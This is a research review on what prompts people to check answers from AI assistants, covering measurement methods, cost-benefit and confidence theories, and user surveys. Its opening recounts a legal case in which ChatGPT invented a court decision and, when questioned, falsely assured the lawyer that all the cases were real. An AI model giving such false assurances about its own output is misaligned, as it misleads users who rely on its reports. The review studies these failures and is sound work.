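# What makes people check AI answers: features of the question and of the answer

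## What counts as checking and how studies measure it

Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, answer questions in readable prose, and some of those answers are false. People can act on an answer straight away or check it first by opening a source, searching the web or asking the assistant for its reasons. Few people have time to check every answer, so researchers study what leads people to check some and accept others. Possible factors include features of the question, such as its difficulty and what the user stands to lose, and features of the answer, such as hedged wording, length, formatting and citations. One claim that particularly needs testing is that people check confident, polished answers less, whether or not those answers are right.

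A 2023 legal case illustrates the decision whether to check an AI answer. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, had to oppose a motion to dismiss his client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The motion depended on a time limit in an aviation treaty, and Schwartz had practised only in state courts. ChatGPT gave him a nonexistent federal appeal decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, that addressed the point he needed.

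According to a transcript in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, what its source was and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that all the cases were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, a law firm's account of his affidavit, lists the same questions. At a hearing, the judge established that Schwartz had also tried to look up the full decision and could not find it (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*). He cited it anyway, reasoning that ChatGPT must have found the case somewhere and that it was perhaps unpublished. It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first brief or only before a later affidavit. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed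 the brief, read it for flow and grammar and opened none of the cases.

### Checking, reliance, trust and agreement

Checking, or verification, is anything a user does to test an answer before using it. In an external check, the user looks outside the assistant's own text by opening a cited page, searching the web or asking another system. Schwartz's search for the full decision was an external check. In an in-conversation check, the user sends a follow-up message asking the assistant for evidence, grounds or confirmation, as Schwartz did when he asked about the source. This takes less effort, but it relies on the system that produced the error. LoDuca's reading for style does not count as checking, because he could not have learned from it whether the cases existed.

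Trust is an attitude towards the assistant, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its answer. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Schwartz checked in both ways and still overrelied on ChatGPT, so checking does not always prevent overreliance. Whether it does also depends on how the user interprets the result of the check.

Many experiments don't record checking directly. They measure agreement instead, meaning whether the user's final answer matches the assistant's. Agreement is easy to score, but people sometimes give the same answer as the assistant without having seen it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine and some without. People who saw the engine's unhedged answers agreed with them 80.9% of the time,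 while people who never saw them gave the same answer 58.4% of the time. On the questions the engine got wrong, about 67% of the final answers from people who saw its unhedged answers were wrong, compared with about 35% from people who worked without it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not capture reliance directly, and use it only to compare conditions.

Agreement is an even worse measure of checking. A user who opens the source, finds the answer confirmed and keeps it will agree with the assistant, but so will a user who glances at the answer and moves on. Rejecting an answer doesn't show that a user checked it either. One participant told Kim and colleagues that a couple of the answers made no sense and that they had used common sense to judge them, so this participant disagreed without checking a source.

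Agreement and checking can also change separately. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people answers to hard medical questions and varied how the screen displayed the model's uncertainty. Shading individual words by their uncertainty raised agreement. Marking the uncertainty of each reasoning step reduced external checking with no matching rise in agreement, so measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the change in checking.

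### The measures and what each one misses

The simplest behavioural record of checking is a click on a cited link. It shows that a person opened a page, but not that they read it or compared it with the answer. A missing click is also weak evidence that the person didn't check. One participant in the medical experiment treated an answer as right if the title of a link matched it, without opening the page. Others find their own sources. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer factual questions with access to a chatbot and the open web. Links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited.

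Experimenters can also put a search tool on the page and count how often people use it, but this count misses searches that people start elsewhere. In a pilot, Yazan and colleagues offered a button that opened DuckDuckGo Lite, a search engine without AI summaries, and participants abandoned it for Google. The researchers then changed the button to open Google.

A browser extension records more, because it logs the address of each page a participant has open. The extension in that experiment did not record what people did within a page or what any AI summary contained. Participants could remove addresses from the log, and some may have used a separate window to avoid it. The extension would also miss any search on a phone. It also changed who took part. Most people who started the survey left after the introduction, which the researchers attributed to the request to install the extension.

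Follow-up messages have the advantage of coming from ordinary use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted 489,283 pairs, each an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of recorded conversations. They label a message "checking" if it asks for evidence, grounds or confirmation, "challenging" if it disputes the answer or offers a correction, and "accepting" if the user proceeds with no visible doubt. Their "checking" therefore covers only checks made within the conversation, and the records contain no source clicks or outside browsing. A user who looks up a date in the official notice counts as challenging if they come back with a different one, and as accepting if they find it confirmed and carry on. The data also exclude answers that drew no reply, though some of those users may have left to look the matter up.

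The labels are also uncertain because a language model assigned them. One human reviewer confirmed 89% of a sample of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody estimated how many checks the model missed.

Self-reports can capture checking that logs cannot record, such as a search on the participant's phone. After every question, Kim and colleagues asked participants what their final answer was based on, and the options included the linked sources and their own web search. Such reports depend on memory, honesty and how people interpret the wording. In that experiment, people reported reading the linked sources far more often than the log recorded them opening one. Asking after every item may also remind people that they are expected to check.

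Rated confidence and time on task are weaker substitutes for measuring checking itself. Confidence is an attitude, and a check can raise or lower it. The step-by-step display that Villavicencio and colleagues tested lowered both people's confidence in their own answers and their external checking. Time can also mislead, because people who check more may finish sooner. In the medical experiment, people without the AI engine reported a web search of their own for 92.9% of questions and took 1.57 minutes a question, while people who saw the engine's unhedged answers reported one for 19.1% and took 2.13 minutes.

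### Wrong answers and right answers

A claim that a cue lowers checking regardless of accuracy means that it lowers both the share of wrong answers people check and the share of right answers they check. Checking is selective when the first share is higher than the second. A single overall checking rate cannot show whether people check selectively.

A hypothetical assistant gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. Without any cue, users check half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones. In this example, checking a wrong answer always exposes the error, and users accept any answer they don't check. The designers try two changes. The first is a confident tone in every answer, which cuts checking to 30% for both wrong and right answers. The second is a quoted passage from the source beside each answer. The passage visibly matches the right answers, and checking of those falls to 25%,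 but it doesn't match the wrong ones, and users still check half of them.

| | Wrong answers checked (of 200) | Right answers checked (of 800) | All checks | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 100 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Confident tone | 60 | 240 | 300 | 140 |
| Quoted passage | 100 | 200 | 300 | 100 |

Each change lowers the overall checking rate from 50% to 30%. The confident tone lets 40 more errors through, while the quoted passage saves users 200 checks without letting any more errors through. The harm from a drop in checking therefore depends on how much of the drop is in checks of wrong answers.

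Checks sometimes fail, as Schwartz's did. If *W* is the number of wrong answers, *c* the share of them that users check and *d* the share of those checks that lead the user to drop the answer, then *W* × (1 − *c* × *d*) errors go uncaught. With *d* at 0.6, 164 errors go uncaught with the confident tone and 140 with the quoted passage. The gap narrows from 40 to 24 because skipping a check matters less when checks often fail.

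The overall checking rate also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong and users checked right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would still make 300 checks with the confident tone, but 375 with the quoted passage. This makes overall rates hard to compare between studies with different error rates, even when people treat each kind of answer the same way.

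To test whether people check wrong answers more often than right ones, an experiment should give some people a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question. Otherwise, a difference in checking may reflect the question. Yazan and colleagues varied correctness in this way and found that people were no more likely to visit a non-AI website after a wrong answer than after a right one. Kim and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues used one fixed answer for each question, so their right and wrong answers belong to different questions. The experiment also needs enough participants, because with too few, a difference large enough to matter may not reach statistical significance. Conversation records such as those of Biswas and Lin cannot be used for this test without further work, because their answers are not labeled as right or wrong.

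### Limits that the experiments share

In all three of these experiments the assistant was wrong on exactly half of the questions. This gives researchers enough wrong answers to analyse, and a participant who always agrees does no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. It probably also increases checking, because people who catch an early mistake have reason to look harder at later answers. Reaching that error rate takes work. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but current models could answer most of them, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves. The choice of questions probably reduces checking. Kim and colleagues selected questions that most lay people cannot answer and that popular search engines do not answer directly, which makes each check slower and less rewarding than a check on an everyday question.

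The way these studies pay participants probably reduces checking. The medical experiment paid a flat $5 for about 20 minutes, so each extra minute spent on a source lowered the participant's hourly wage. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 a question, so at most 60 pence depended on the accuracy of six answers. Someone asking about their own symptom, or a lawyer with a filing due, has much more to lose from a wrong answer.

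The participants are paid to take online studies, which could bias the measured rate of checking either way. They may check less because they have an incentive to finish quickly, or more because they need to protect their approval ratings. Kim and colleagues, for example, required a rating of 99% and at least 2,000 completed tasks. Data cleaning tends to raise the rate because it can remove people who never check along with careless participants. Yazan and colleagues removed anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, though some of those people may have been behaving as they do at home.

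The last feature these studies share is that they made checking easy or clearly allowed it. Villavicencio and colleagues put links and a search tool on the same screen as the answer. In the browser-log experiment, a button opened a page of results for the question without any typing. Participants in the medical experiment learned at the start that they could use any resource. Ordinary chat windows seldom make checking this easy or so clearly allowed, so these conditions should raise the rate of checking.

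A checking rate from one of these experiments is a poor estimate of how often people check at home or at work, because it is biased in both directions by unknown amounts. Differences between randomly assigned groups are safer to interpret, since each group had the same pay, tools and share of wrong answers. But if the experiment encourages checking so strongly that nearly everyone does it, even these differences can understate the effect of a confident tone.

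## Theories of when people check

Checking takes time and effort, and it pays off only when the answer is wrong. The simplest theory is that people weigh the cost of a check against the loss it might prevent. Let *p* be the user's own estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and *L* the loss from using a wrong answer. Someone who acts on an unchecked answer then expects to lose *p* × *L*. A check costs *c* and has a chance *d* of revealing an error, so it leaves an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is worth its cost when

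*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a £10 train ticket is valid on an earlier train, and will lose the £10 if the assistant wrongly says yes. They think the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. Looking at the train company's website would reveal an error 80% of the time, and they would pay up to £0.50 to avoid the effort. Checking is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £10, or £0.40, which is less than £0.50, so they don't check. If the assistant hedges and their estimate rises to 20%, checking is worth £1.60, so they check.

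This user checks whenever they put the chance of error above 6.25%, which is *c* divided by *d* × *L*. A confident tone that lowers their estimate from 20% to 5% therefore prevents a check, but lowering it from 5% to 1% makes no difference because they already wouldn't check at 5%. If the ticket cost £100, the threshold would be 0.625%, and the tone would have to remove almost all doubt to prevent a check. On this theory, confident wording should matter less when the stakes are high.

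A citation can make a user more or less likely to check. If a link to the ticket rules cuts the cost of checking to £0.20, a user who estimates a 5% chance that the answer is wrong now checks, because the check is worth £0.40. But the link may also make the answer look more reliable, and even random citations can raise trust. If the user's estimate falls to 2%, the check is worth only £0.16 and the user skips it.

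The formula does not include whether the answer is actually wrong, so an error affects the decision to check only if something the user can notice makes wrong answers look more doubtful, or easier to check, than right ones. Otherwise, even a user who follows the formula perfectly will check wrong answers no more often than right ones.

### Light checks, thorough checks and dropped answers

Users also choose how thoroughly to check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of AI agents that pass work along a chain, contains the rule that a more thorough check is worthwhile if its extra cost is no more than the extra loss it prevents. The same rule can describe a person's choice. In the train example, reading the title of a link might cost £0.05 and reveal 20% of errors. At *p* = 0.05 this saves £0.10, so it is worthwhile.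 Opening and reading the page costs another £0.45 and raises *d* to 0.8, but saves only another £0.30, so the user stops at the title. At *p* = 0.2 the extra saving is £1.20, and the user reads the page. The participant in the medical experiment who accepted answers with matching link titles may have been making a light check of this kind.

The formula compares checking an answer with using it unchecked, but the user can also ignore the answer. Suppose the earlier train is worth £2 to the user, who can otherwise wait for the train they booked. If they think the answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, checking leaves them £0.50 worse off on average than waiting, because checking takes effort and misses some errors. The user accepts the answer when *p* is below 6.25%, checks it between 6.25% and 37.5%, and ignores it above that. A mild hedge can therefore lead the user to check the answer,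 while a strong one leads them to ignore it.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) extends this reasoning to a whole population, using a model in which AI systems learn from what people write. Some people repeat an AI answer unchecked, and others check it and work out the right answer themselves when it is wrong. Under certain conditions, the population settles at the level of AI accuracy where the two strategies do equally well on average. Above that level, checking is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, checking subtracts 0.1, and working out the answer subtracts another 0.5. The AI is then right 80% of the time. If checking subtracts only 0.05, the AI is right 90% of the time. The model implies that people check less as assistants improve, provided they notice the improvement.

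### A test of costs and benefits

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested the cost-benefit theory in five studies with 731 people. They varied the effort a task required and the reward for getting it right, though they didn't use the formula above. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The researchers measured how often people overrelied on the AI.

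When the AI gave only a suggestion, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path on the maze reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but made no clear difference in the easy and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. Their second study supports this. Written directions such as "left, left, up", which people had to trace for themselves, led to more overreliance than the highlighted path and worked no better than no explanation.

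In the hardest mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned a bonus of $0.50 than when it earned $0.01. In another study, people chose between solving mazes without an explanation for 100 credits and solving them with one for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

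These results show that people respond to effort and reward, but they don't show how often people checked, because someone who rejected a wrong suggestion may have either traced the AI's path or solved the maze alone. The mazes also made errors unusually easy to see, since every wrong path went through a wall, while a false sentence from an assistant has no such visible mark. In a small exploratory study, the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

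Under the theory, people could check answers to difficult questions either more or less often. Harder mazes took more effort to check, but the simulated AI was as accurate in them as in easy ones. With ordinary questions, users may expect an assistant to make more mistakes on hard ones, which would raise *p* and could outweigh the extra effort of checking.

### How people judge whether an answer is right

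The cost-benefit theory doesn't explain how users estimate *p*. Users often ask an assistant because they don't know the answer, so they have to judge the assistant's reply by other signs.

People may judge whether an answer needs checking by how easily it comes to mind. The psychologist Valerie Thompson and colleagues proposed that an answer that comes quickly and easily creates a "feeling of rightness", and that people think less about an answer when this feeling is strong. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) tested this idea with Thompson's method in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*. They had 40 students judge whether the conclusions of short logical arguments followed from the premises. The students first answered as fast as they could and rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to be right, then answered again with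 no time limit.

Students spent less time on the second answer when they felt surer of the first, with an average correlation of −0.44. First answers they kept had an average rating of 5.35, compared with 3.86 for those they changed. Stewart and colleagues also slowed the mouse on half of the trials, which added about three seconds to the first answer. This had no effect on the feeling of rightness, which suggests that the feeling comes from how easily people think of an answer, not from the total time taken.

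The students in this experiment judged answers they had produced themselves. Applying the theory to AI answers requires assuming that easy-to-read text creates the same feeling as an answer that comes easily to mind. The theory applies more directly when an assistant gives the answer the user already had in mind.

People also judge an answer by how confident its source sounds. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One advisor's confidence roughly matched his accuracy, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor and to think he knew more. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy.

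The shortcut can fail once people discover a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked participants to judge two witnesses to a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later argued that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about a source's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

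Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, examined what happens when evidence of an advisor's accuracy costs something. Students estimated people's weights from five photographs, with advice from a fictional advisor who sounded either very confident or unsure. The advisor was either right about all five or wrong about all five. Students who received free feedback on the advisor's accuracy rated confident advisors who were wrong as less credible than unsure advisors who were wrong. Without feedback, students moved their estimates an average of 93% of the way towards a confident advisor's figure and 60% of the way towards an unsure advisor's, whether the advisor was right or wrong.

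A third group of 126 students could buy the feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a good estimate could earn at most two. Students with a confident advisor bought it 0.63 times out of five on average, compared with 1.58 times for students with an unsure advisor. Students bought it equally often whether the advisor was right or wrong. This is close to the claim that people check confident answers less whether or not they are right. But buying the feedback differed from checking an AI answer, because students decided before seeing each photograph and got the feedback only after their final estimate. They could use it to learn whether to trust the advisor in future, but not to correct the current answer.

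Even so, the experiment suggests how misplaced trust could last. People lose faith in a confident source when they find it wrong, but its confidence makes them less likely to check. However, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, although this difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain.

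Miriam Metzger and Andrew Flanagin study how people judge websites, and Biswas and Lin cite their work to explain why people use shortcuts when evaluating a source takes effort. One shortcut, called expectancy violation, is to trust a website less when it differs from what they expected, for example because it has spelling mistakes or asks for unnecessary personal details. People might also trust an AI answer less if it contradicts itself or lacks sources where they expect them.

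Dan Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways people guard against false information from others. People can be vigilant about the source, by asking whether it is competent and honest, or about the content, by comparing it with what they already believe. Vigilance about content can lead a user to question a confident, well-written answer because its claim seems implausible, but it offers little protection against a false claim that fits what the user already believes.

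### The dispute over hard-to-read text

If easy answers receive less thought, making text harder to read might make people think more. In a 2007 study, Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students given the problems in a clear font solved 1.90 of the three on average, and those given a hard-to-read font solved 2.45. Alter and colleagues suggested that students mistook the difficulty of reading the problems for difficulty in the problems themselves, and so thought harder.

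Later experiments did not support this result. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, covering 7,367 people in total. People averaged 1.43 correct answers with the clear font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hard-to-read font ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, so any real benefit is probably tiny. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found significantly higher scores with the hard-to-read font.

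The original result came entirely from one of the three problems, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard-to-read font and 4 of 20 in the clear one. In a larger sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues calculated that if half of the clear-font group had also solved it, the original difference would not have been statistically significant.

Alter and two colleagues responded that a hard-to-read font might help only people who can solve the problems. Meyer and colleagues tested this in several ways and found no benefit among Yale students, or among people who solved all three problems after hearing that the tempting answers were wrong. People took slightly longer with the hard-to-read font, about 53 seconds compared with 50, but this may just be extra reading time. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math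 and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, regardless of people's skill with numbers.

In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, a reading experiment, a hard-to-read font lowered readers' motivation without improving their comprehension. There is therefore little reason to expect users to check AI answers more if the answers are harder to read.

These experiments don't show whether polish reduces checking, because the participants solved problems themselves rather than checking someone else's answers. Polish may also reduce checking without making text easier to read, if users take tidy formatting and a complete structure as signs that an answer is reliable, as they might a confident tone.

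### What the theories predict for AI answers

The table lists each theory's predictions for the features of questions and answers. "More" and "less" refer to how often people check, and a dash means the theory makes no clear prediction.

| Feature | Costs and benefits | Fluency and feeling of rightness | Confidence and calibration | Expectations and vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | More | — | — | More |
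| Surprising claim | More, unless the user drops the answer | More, if another answer comes to mind first | — | More |
| Hedge | More, unless the user drops the answer | — | More at first | More, if the user expected certainty |
| Greater length | Less if checking takes longer, more if *p* rises | Less if easy to read, more if hard | Less, if length looks like knowledge | — |
| More polish | Less, if *p* falls | Less | Less, if polish looks like competence | Less, if the user would notice flaws |
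| Citations | Either | — | Less, if they make the source seem reliable | Less, if users expect them |

The theories disagree about how much higher stakes increase checking. On the cost-benefit theory, a large enough potential loss justifies checking even an answer that is very probably right. But if an answer feels right, the user may never stop to consider the loss. Higher stakes would then increase checking less for fluent answers than for awkward ones. An experiment could test this by varying both the stakes and how fluently the same answers are written.

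Surprise should lead users to check more answers, but it will direct those checks to false answers only if the users' existing beliefs are reliable. A user with a mistaken belief may check a true answer that contradicts it and accept a false one that agrees with it. A user may also find a very surprising claim so unlikely that they dismiss it without checking.

A hedge should raise *p* for the answer that contains it, but hedging could also reduce checking of later answers. If users find that an assistant hedges its wrong answers and states its right ones plainly, they have good reason to check its plain answers less, which would make their checking more selective. If the hedges don't match the errors, users who follow them will check hedged answers that are correct and miss errors in plain ones.

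 They would check right answers that happen to carry a hedge and accept wrong ones that don't.

In the cost-benefit theory, an answer's length can both encourage and discourage checking. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 18%. A user who reasons this way has more cause to check a long answer than a short one, but also has more claims to check. A user who goes by general impression may instead take the length as a sign of thorough work, which lowers *p* even though the real chance of an error is higher.

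The predicted effect of confident wording depends on whether the user has seen the assistant make mistakes. Users who haven't are predicted to check its confident answers less than its tentative ones, whether the answers are right or wrong. Once they catch a confident mistake, they are predicted to trust the assistant's confidence less and check more. Experiments that never tell participants which answers were wrong mostly measure how people behave before they catch a mistake, but regular users may already have caught one.

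## What users say makes them check

Many regular users have caught an assistant in a mistake, so researchers can ask them how they now decide which answers to check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people about ChatGPT and its hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. Nearly all the respondents lived in Germany or Switzerland. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 68% said they had come across a hallucination.

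The online questionnaire ran from December 2024 to January 2025, with 4 multiple-choice and 11 open questions. One researcher sorted the written answers into categories and another checked the sorting. The answers show what reasons people give, but the team found participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

Of these users, 38% said they always verify the information they get, 51% said they verify it selectively and 11% said they never do. Ryser and colleagues define verification as using external sources or one's own knowledge, so some of those who verify may only compare an answer with what they already know.

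### Reasons for checking and for skipping it

A quarter of the participants said they decide whether to check an answer based on what could happen if it were wrong. One checks information for a university essay because it has to be correct. Others rely on their impression of the answer. One participant checks only answers that "seem wrong or unclear", and another follows their gut instinct when an answer seems strange.

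One participant said they were more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when they knew too little to judge the answer, and when the answer seemed illogical. The first and third reasons fit the cost-benefit theory well, since a greater impact raises *L* and an illogical answer raises *p*. The second fits less clearly, because people who know little about a topic may also find it harder to check.

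Participants skipped checking when they wanted simple facts or general knowledge, or when the information didn't matter to them personally. Only 3% explained why they don't check. One had thought ChatGPT was reputable, and another trusted that its information came from valid Google sources. Ryser and colleagues attribute most of the missing checks to a lack of expertise, but both explanations are about trust in ChatGPT, not knowledge of a topic.

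In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three real tasks, said whether they had thought critically during each one, and explained why or why not. Asking about specific tasks gives people less room to describe how they would like to behave. The researchers kept 936 of these examples, and participants reported critical thinking in 59% of them.

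Critical thinking here covers much more than checking, including setting a goal, rewriting a prompt and adjusting the style of a text. Comparing the output with an outside source was described by 114 participants, and 23 described examining the sources that the AI cited. The reasons in the table therefore apply to other kinds of care as well as to checking.

| Reason | Effect on critical thinking | Participants naming it (of 319) |
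|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a bad outcome | Encourages | 116 |
| Improving the quality of the work | Encourages | 74 |
| Developing a skill | Encourages | 13 |
| Trust in the AI and reliance on it | Discourages | 83 |
| Difficulty improving the AI's response | Discourages | 72 |
| Difficulty inspecting the response | Discourages | 58 |
| A task that seems trivial | Discourages | 55 |
| Lack of time | Discourages | 44 |
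| Output that is secondary to the user's goal | Discourages | 14 |
| Checking is not part of the job | Discourages | 11 |

High stakes can discourage checking when the user could lose something by being slow. One participant double-checked documents for a pharmacist's professional development review because a mistake could lead to suspension. A sales representative, who risked losing their job if they missed a daily quota, used AI to work faster and had little time to think about the results. Both had their livelihood at stake, but only the first worried about a wrong answer. In the cost-benefit formula, the quota raises the cost of a check, *c*, and leaves *L* unchanged.

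The two surveys also differ on how a lack of knowledge affects checking. The participant in the German-language survey was more likely to check answers they couldn't judge for themselves, while participants in the survey by Lee and colleagues said a lack of knowledge was an obstacle to checking. One said that it is hard to tell whether the AI is right about a topic you don't know, such as a translation or a maths problem. Both accounts can be true, because people who know little about a topic have more reason to look for help, but they can't spot an error by reading and may not know which source to open.

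### Confidence in the AI and reported effort

Lee and colleagues also asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale for each task, their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. With other factors held constant, each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, if one participant had a 60% chance of reporting it, an otherwise similar participant with one more point of confidence in the AI would have about a 43% chance. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output with about 36% higher odds.

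Participants also compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI. One was evaluation, which meant judging and quality-checking. Participants said it took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples they rated for it, and more in 16%. Greater confidence in the AI was associated with less reported effort in five of the six activities, most strongly for evaluation. Moving from the lowest to the highest confidence corresponds to a drop of about 0.9 points on the five-point effort scale, slightly less than the step from "about the same" to "less effort".

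Lower effort doesn't necessarily mean less checking, because AI might also make checking easier. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some participants confused the effort of doing the task with the effort of thinking critically about it.

The survey also does not show that confidence in the AI causes people to think less critically. People may be more confident in the AI on simple tasks, where there is less to check. Rarely checking could also keep people confident, because they would find few errors. And these ratings measure users' confidence in the AI, which could come from past experience rather than from how confident an answer sounds.

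Participants' general trust in generative AI had almost no relation to whether they reported thinking critically. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found something similar in a survey of 153 chatbot users, most of them young students in technical subjects. The correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. When Pyae left out five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12, and the interval still included zero. Pyae measured trust and double-checking by agreement with a single statement each, so the survey could easily have missed a weak link.

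In the browser logs Yazan and colleagues collected, however, people who trusted chatbots more were clearly less likely to open a non-AI website. The two studies recruited different people and measured trust differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But people may also say they double-check regardless of how much they trust chatbots, and then act differently.

### Triggers in newer surveys

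Pyae also asked participants about times they had trusted or doubted a chatbot, and 108 gave an account. Most of those who described doubts pointed to particular kinds of failure, especially mathematical errors and invented references. Some mentioned confident but wrong answers, such as one about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Others became suspicious when the chatbot apologised and gave in to a complaint without a logical reason.

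When Pyae asked participants which outputs they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. These answers suggest the type of content can prompt a check before the user has noticed anything wrong. For some participants, checking was a habit. One said they usually trusted a response when they had supplied all the necessary data, but still always checked it.

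For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Participants could choose several reasons for double-checking from a list. The most common were wanting accurate information for themselves (58.5%) and wanting it to be accurate before sharing it (52.2%), while 38.9% chose important or high-stakes subjects. The two most common reasons could apply to almost any answer, so they do little to explain why someone checks one answer and accepts the next. Participants were also divided on whether they check only when information seems obviously false, averaging 3.12 on a five-point agreement scale.

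Past trouble with unreliable answers may also make people check more. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey about the extra work people do to make AI usable, 91.5% of users who had problems with unreliable output said they cross-checked it, compared with 80.8% of other users. People with poor internet connections checked slightly less than others, probably because looking something up also needs a connection. The figures for unreliable output compare groups of people, so they don't show which answers people chose to check.

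### What people say about tone and polish

In these accounts, people mostly say they check because an error would matter or because something in the answer seems wrong. They seldom mention the answer's length, tone or polish. The list Warren and colleagues offered included information that "seems suspect or unreliable" but nothing about how an answer is written, so participants could raise style only under "other". The surveys with open questions did let people mention style.

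When people did mention style, they usually weren't describing a decision to check. Pyae's participants recalled confident answers that they already knew were wrong, which doesn't show whether the confidence had made them more or less likely to check. In the survey of knowledge workers, one participant rewrote phrases such as "groundbreaking and fundamental analysis" because they didn't suit a scientific abstract, but he didn't say that the wording also led him to check the facts.

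People said more about confidence when researchers raised it. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a medical chatbot with high- and low-confidence labels. One participant said they could use such a label to judge how much research to do themselves. Another took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". This fits the claim about confident answers, though she was imagining how she would respond to a label, not describing a real decision. Several participants also saw links as a sign that the AI had gathered evidence.

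### Why these accounts cannot settle the matter

Users can honestly say why they check an answer without noticing what made it seem worth checking. Suppose a user gets 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and checks every one that seems implausible. If the answers are plainly written, 12 wrong ones and 8 right ones seem implausible, so the user checks 20. If the same answers are written in a confident, polished style, only 6 wrong ones and 4 right ones seem implausible, so the user checks 10. In both cases the user will truthfully say, "I check answers that seem implausible," and has no reason to mention the style, even though it halved the checking of both wrong and right answers.

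None of these surveys shows that style works this way, but *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) extends the link between feeling sure and thinking less to people evaluating AI output. They could notice that they feel sure without noticing why.

Another difficulty is that people can remember being suspicious only of errors that seemed wrong to them. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, more than half of those who had come across hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. People could not describe the ones they had missed. One participant said they hadn't noticed any hallucinations but couldn't rule out that they had been affected.

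Errors can be hard to notice even when people are looking for them. Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine and asked how accurate it was. Some wrong answers contained serious errors, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. On a five-point scale, people rated wrong answers 3.63 on average and right answers 3.78. If people check only answers that seem wrong, a difference this small would lead them to check wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones.

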